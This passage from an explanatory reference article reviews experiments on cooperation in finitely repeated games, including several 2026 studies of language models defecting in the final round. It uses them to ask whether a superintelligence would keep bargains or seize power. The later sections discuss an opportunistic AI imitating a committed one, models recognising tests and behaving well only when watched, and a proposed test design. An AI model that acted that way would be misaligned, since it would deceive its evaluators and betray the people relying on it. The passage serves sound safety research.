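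*Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Mao, Dworkin and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment long enough to show whether the unraveling would finish. Over 20 consecutive weekdays, 94 players played up to 400 ten-round games each. The typical first defection moved earlier for several days but stopped moving after about a week. Roughly 40 per cent of the players avoided defecting first even though this substantially reduced their payoffs. Mao and colleagues call them resilient cooperators. In simulations, a large enough minority of such people could stop the unraveling permanently, because the other players kept meeting partners worth cooperating with.

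These resilient cooperators are the closest human equivalent to a committed AI. Their number matters because if people thought that 40 per cent of AIs were committed, and if they stood to lose as much from a seizure as they gained from an honoured bargain, they would supply for certain in the first four rounds of the five-round trust game (calculated for this reference). Players in a laboratory know roughly what other people are like, but nobody has a comparable estimate of how many superintelligences would be committed.

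### Do better reasoners stop sooner?

Most of the volunteers in these experiments had no special skill at reasoning backwards, so two groups of economists tested chess players. In *Field Centipedes*, Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009) had highly ranked players play the centipede game, in which backward induction implies that the first player should take the money at once. First players did so 69 per cent of the time, and grandmasters did so every time.

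Levitt, List and Sadoff (2011), in *Checkmate*, got a very different result. Their chess players almost never took the money at the first move. Yet many of them solved a counting game that can be won only by reasoning backwards from the end. Their skill at that game did not predict how they played the centipede game. People who can do the induction may still pass because they doubt that their partner will follow it, or because they want both players to do well. A superintelligence's ability to do the induction is therefore not enough to predict how it would play.

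### Twenty-five models in ten-round games

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is the largest study of this kind on language models. Affonso ran 25 models through 38 games and examined how they behaved towards the end of 7,668 ten-round games of cooperation, many of them versions of the prisoner's dilemma. In the standard version, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

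The prompt described the payoffs in words and gave the total number of rounds (ten, all with the same player), the current round number, and a full record of earlier rounds. Neutral letters such as J and F stood for the two options, and Affonso varied the letters and their order so that a preference for one of them could not affect the results.

Sixteen models, most of them cheaper, played against each other, against copies of themselves and against scripted opponents. Nine leading models played only against scripts, facing each script once in each game. The scripts included tit-for-tat, one that always cooperated, one that always defected and one that chose at random. The table gives the percentage of games in which selected models cooperated.

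| Model | Developer | Games | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 72 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 71 | 100% | 64.8% | 56.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 90 | 100% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 87 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 61 | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 56 | 62.5% | 30.4% | 0% |
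| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 68 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | OpenAI | 378 | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google | 616 | 12.8% | 5.5% | 1.0% |

Affonso puts human cooperation in the last round of such games at 10 to 20 per cent. This is only roughly comparable with the models' figures, which also include other games. In one of them, players harvest from a shared resource that collapses if they take too much, so holding back can be a player's best move even in the last round.

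Opus 4.6 cooperated in just over half of its last rounds, but its defections may have been responses to a partner's defection in the previous round rather than to the approaching end of the game. Over all rounds, it cooperated 93 per cent of the time if its partner had cooperated in the previous round, and less than 5 per cent of the time if its partner had defected. If 59 per cent of its scripted partners cooperated in round 9, those rates alone would produce its cooperation rate in round 10, the last round (calculated for this reference).

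Affonso suggests that the newer Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, and notes that fairness and mutual benefit came up in their written reasoning even in the last round. He accepts that they may instead simply not have been inclined to apply backward induction. An AI that valued cooperation for its own sake would be a committed type, but one that just hadn't reasoned backward from the end might start to seize as soon as something prompted it to do so.

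Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 33 of its 61 games in round 9 and in none of them in round 10. Its written reasoning also shifted in round 10, from trust and reputation to strategy and defection. Affonso compares this with the "Gang of Four" model, in which a player builds up trust and then exploits it. But an opportunistic player in a reputation equilibrium usually begins to defect at random some rounds before the end. Defecting only in the last round is the best reply to tit-for-tat. In the standard game it earns 32 points, while cooperating throughout or defecting in both of the last two rounds earns 30 (calculated for this reference). Gemini took the first step of the backward induction and would have gained nothing against these partners by taking another. GPT-4.1 did almost the same.

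In the trust game, such a model would keep the interim promise but break the lasting one. Judging it by its average cooperation rate would also be dangerous, because over all rounds Gemini 3 Pro cooperated about as often as Gemini 3 Flash and slightly more often than GPT-4.1.

GPT-5 Nano defected almost from the start, as backward induction implies it should, and cooperated only 2 per cent of the time even after its partner had cooperated. This is weak evidence that it used backward induction, because a model that chose based only on the current round's payoffs would also defect.

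### When the last round is hidden

*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) reports on 400 repeated prisoner's dilemmas among seven models, with the same payoffs as Affonso's standard game. The models could exchange messages before each decision. Every game lasted 15 rounds, but the prompt gave only the current round number, not the length of the game. The models cooperated in about 95 per cent of their valid replies in the first two rounds and in 90 per cent in rounds 11 to 15.

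In the March 2026 first version of their paper, Pechon-Elkins and Chun treated this as a departure from backward induction. They later corrected that claim because the models did not know which round was last.

The researchers also withdrew an apparent finding that one model, Kimi K2, chose strategically when to defect. A limit on reply length had cut off its reasoning before it gave an answer, and the software recorded each empty reply as a defection. This happened in 1,498 of its 1,920 moves and accounted for most of an apparent decline in cooperation across all the models. Anyone studying defection near the end of a game therefore needs to check first that the model chose to defect.

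GPT-5 Mini played in both studies. It cooperated only 6 per cent of the time in Affonso's games, which had a known end, but in more than a third of its moves in the other study, where the end was hidden. The second figure is a lower limit, worked out for this reference from the pooled results. The hidden end may explain part of the difference, but so may the messages, the different opponents and the wording of the prompts. To separate these causes, a study would have to change only whether the end is known.

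Zhu and colleagues came closer to this with their donation game, in which public reports can lead strangers to help a player. They tested eight models, half of them reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. When the game had a known number of rounds, the reasoning models mostly refused to give, even with public reports. When it had no fixed end, DeepSeek-V3.1 in its reasoning mode reached 100 per cent cooperation with public reports, and o4-mini reached 98 per cent. Without reports, neither gave anything. Some of the ordinary chat models kept giving in the game with a known end, although giving did not benefit them.

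The reasoning models therefore followed the theory closely. But Zhu and colleagues had instructed every model to pursue its own long-term gain, while Affonso gave no system prompt, the standing instruction that tells a model what role to play. The results from Zhu and colleagues show how well a model can pursue a selfish goal it is given, but they are not evidence about which goals it would have without the instruction.

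Smaller models may respond to a game being finite without reasoning through what that implies. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested six sizes of the open model Qwen 2.5 in a game where four players each choose how many of their 20 tokens to put into a shared pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 to every player, so a selfish player gives nothing. The largest model gave between 1.8 and 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end than when it had a known one. Yet when Teo told it that this was the final round, it still gave its usual amount in nearly every setting. Human contributions in the same game fell by about 0.9 tokens a round.

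Teo concludes that the model recognized a type of game and recalled a suitable level of generosity, without calculating anything from its position in the game. Such an AI would resemble Seven's player who must use one rule in every round. Affonso's results suggest that larger models do not have this limitation.

Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Coopshift*, isolated the effect of the horizon more directly by giving models identical records of past play and telling them either that this was the last round or that there was a 99 per cent chance of another. They tested 21 versions of seven open models at different stages of training. The models' choices depended on which they were told, though the size of the effect varied with the game and the stage of training.

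Training also mattered in their longer games, in which models played 200 rounds against copies of themselves without knowing when play would stop. Letting a model see the most recent 40 rounds instead of the most recent two reduced cooperation by about 1 percentage point in models that had only had their initial training on text. The reduction was about 8 points in models that had then been trained on example answers, and about 11 in models that had also been trained on preferences or rewards. The developers presumably did not intend this effect.

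Cooperation does not seem to unravel among models the way it does among people. Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, had five copies of a small open model play a series of ten-round prisoner's dilemmas with one another. When people play such a series, the first defection comes steadily earlier as they play more games. The models' cooperation often broke down irregularly, sometimes through a stray early defection, which made the human pattern hard to see. When the experimenters told two of the five copies to act as resilient cooperators, the other three cooperated more if they were reasoning models, but not if they were ordinary chat models.

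Jung and colleagues also added a one-sentence reminder to the prompt that the best move in a single round may not give the highest total. With this reminder, the reasoning model they tested cooperated more and defected later. Its behaviour in the original games was therefore not a settled trait, since one added sentence changed it.

### What the games cannot show about a superintelligence

The stakes in all these games were trivial for the models. Camerer and Weigelt's borrowers could take their winnings home, but a language model has no obvious use for points. In Affonso's standard game, betraying a tit-for-tat partner in the last round earned only 2 extra points out of about 30. A model that passes up 2 points might still betray a partner for a planet's worth of land and energy.

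A model may also recognize the game as a prisoner's dilemma, which appears in many textbooks. Replacing "cooperate" and "defect" with J and F does little to disguise the payoffs. The model may then defect in round 10 because it thinks that is the correct answer to an exercise, or cooperate because it expects people to like that answer. In either case, it might act differently if it believed the consequences were real.

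The models also did not gain power over their partners. The payoffs were the same in round 10 as in round 1, and the partner was no weaker or less useful. None of these experiments tested how a model behaves as its partner becomes less useful and less able to resist.

Even if the games measured a real disposition, it might not carry over to the next model. In the last round, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated 32 per cent of the time and its successor, Sonnet 4.6, 59 per cent. Across all rounds of Affonso's cooperation games, cooperation fell from 50 per cent with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent with GPT-5 Nano among OpenAI's small models, and rose from 8 per cent with Gemini 2.0 to 57 per cent with Gemini 3 among Google's Flash models. Affonso could not predict these changes from the models' abilities or from what their developers had announced. The gap between the models he tested and a superintelligence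 would be much larger than one generation.

Even with realistic stakes and a stable disposition, the hardest problem would remain, because an opportunistic AI can imitate a committed one until seizing the prize is to its advantage. In a ten-round game against tit-for-tat, the two would behave differently only in the last round, and only if the opportunistic AI thinks the prize is worth having and does not suspect a test.

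A betrayal is therefore much more informative than good behaviour. Gemini 3 Pro's drop to zero is good evidence that it would not keep a promise for its own sake in games like these, while Opus 4.6's steadiness is weaker evidence that it would keep one. Suppose an AI is equally likely to be committed or opportunistic, and an opportunistic one has an 80 per cent chance of recognising the test and behaving well. Passing the test then raises the probability that the AI is committed from 50 to only 56 per cent. If that chance were 20 per cent, passing would raise the probability to 83 per cent (calculated for this reference). A superintelligence would probably be better at recognising tests than any model so far.

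### A test closer to the real bargain

A better experiment would let the partner's value decline on a schedule that the model knows. In one possible design, worked out for this reference, the model plays the AI's part in a trust game of up to 20 rounds. An honoured bargain is worth 10 points to it in round 1, 9.5 in round 2, and so on down to 0.5 in round 20. In any round in which its partner supplies, the model can seize a store of points on top of that round's trade instead of honouring the bargain, which ends the game. After each round there is a 5 per cent chance that the game stops without warning and the store is lost, so the model takes a risk by waiting.

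If the partner keeps supplying until the first seizure, a model that maximizes only its points should wait as long as the next round's trade is worth more than the risk of losing the store. The size of the store then determines when the model should seize.

| Points in the store | Round in which an opportunistic model seizes | Value of trade in that round |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 1.5 |
| 50 | 15 | 3 |
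| 100 | 10 | 5.5 |
| 200 | 1 | 10 |

A committed model would never seize the store, however large it was. A model that followed one habit for all games of this type might seize it at some point, but the timing would not depend on the store's size. Varying that size would therefore distinguish three kinds of model that look alike in a standard ten-round game. It would also show whether a model that ignores a small store seizes a large one, which an experiment with a fixed temptation of 2 points cannot show.

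The experimenters could then vary who knows the schedule. In one condition, only the model would know it, and its partner, a person playing for money, would know only that trade might lose its value some day. In another, both would know the schedule, and each would know that the other knew it. People who could see the decline coming would probably stop supplying early. An opportunistic model with a store of 100 that expected its partner to stop after round 8 should seize in round 8 instead of round 10. A model that moved its betrayal forward in this way would be reasoning about its partner's reasoning, as backward induction requires, and not just reacting to the last round.

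Points would still be a poor prize. It might help to set the game inside a long task and let the model seize something it needed for that task, such as its partner's computing time. The prize would then be useful to the model outside the game, and the model might be less likely to detect the test.

Before trusting the results, the experimenters should also run the test on models they have deliberately trained to be opportunistic and to hide it. If those models behaved well until the end and left the store alone, the experimenters could infer very little from good behaviour in any other model.
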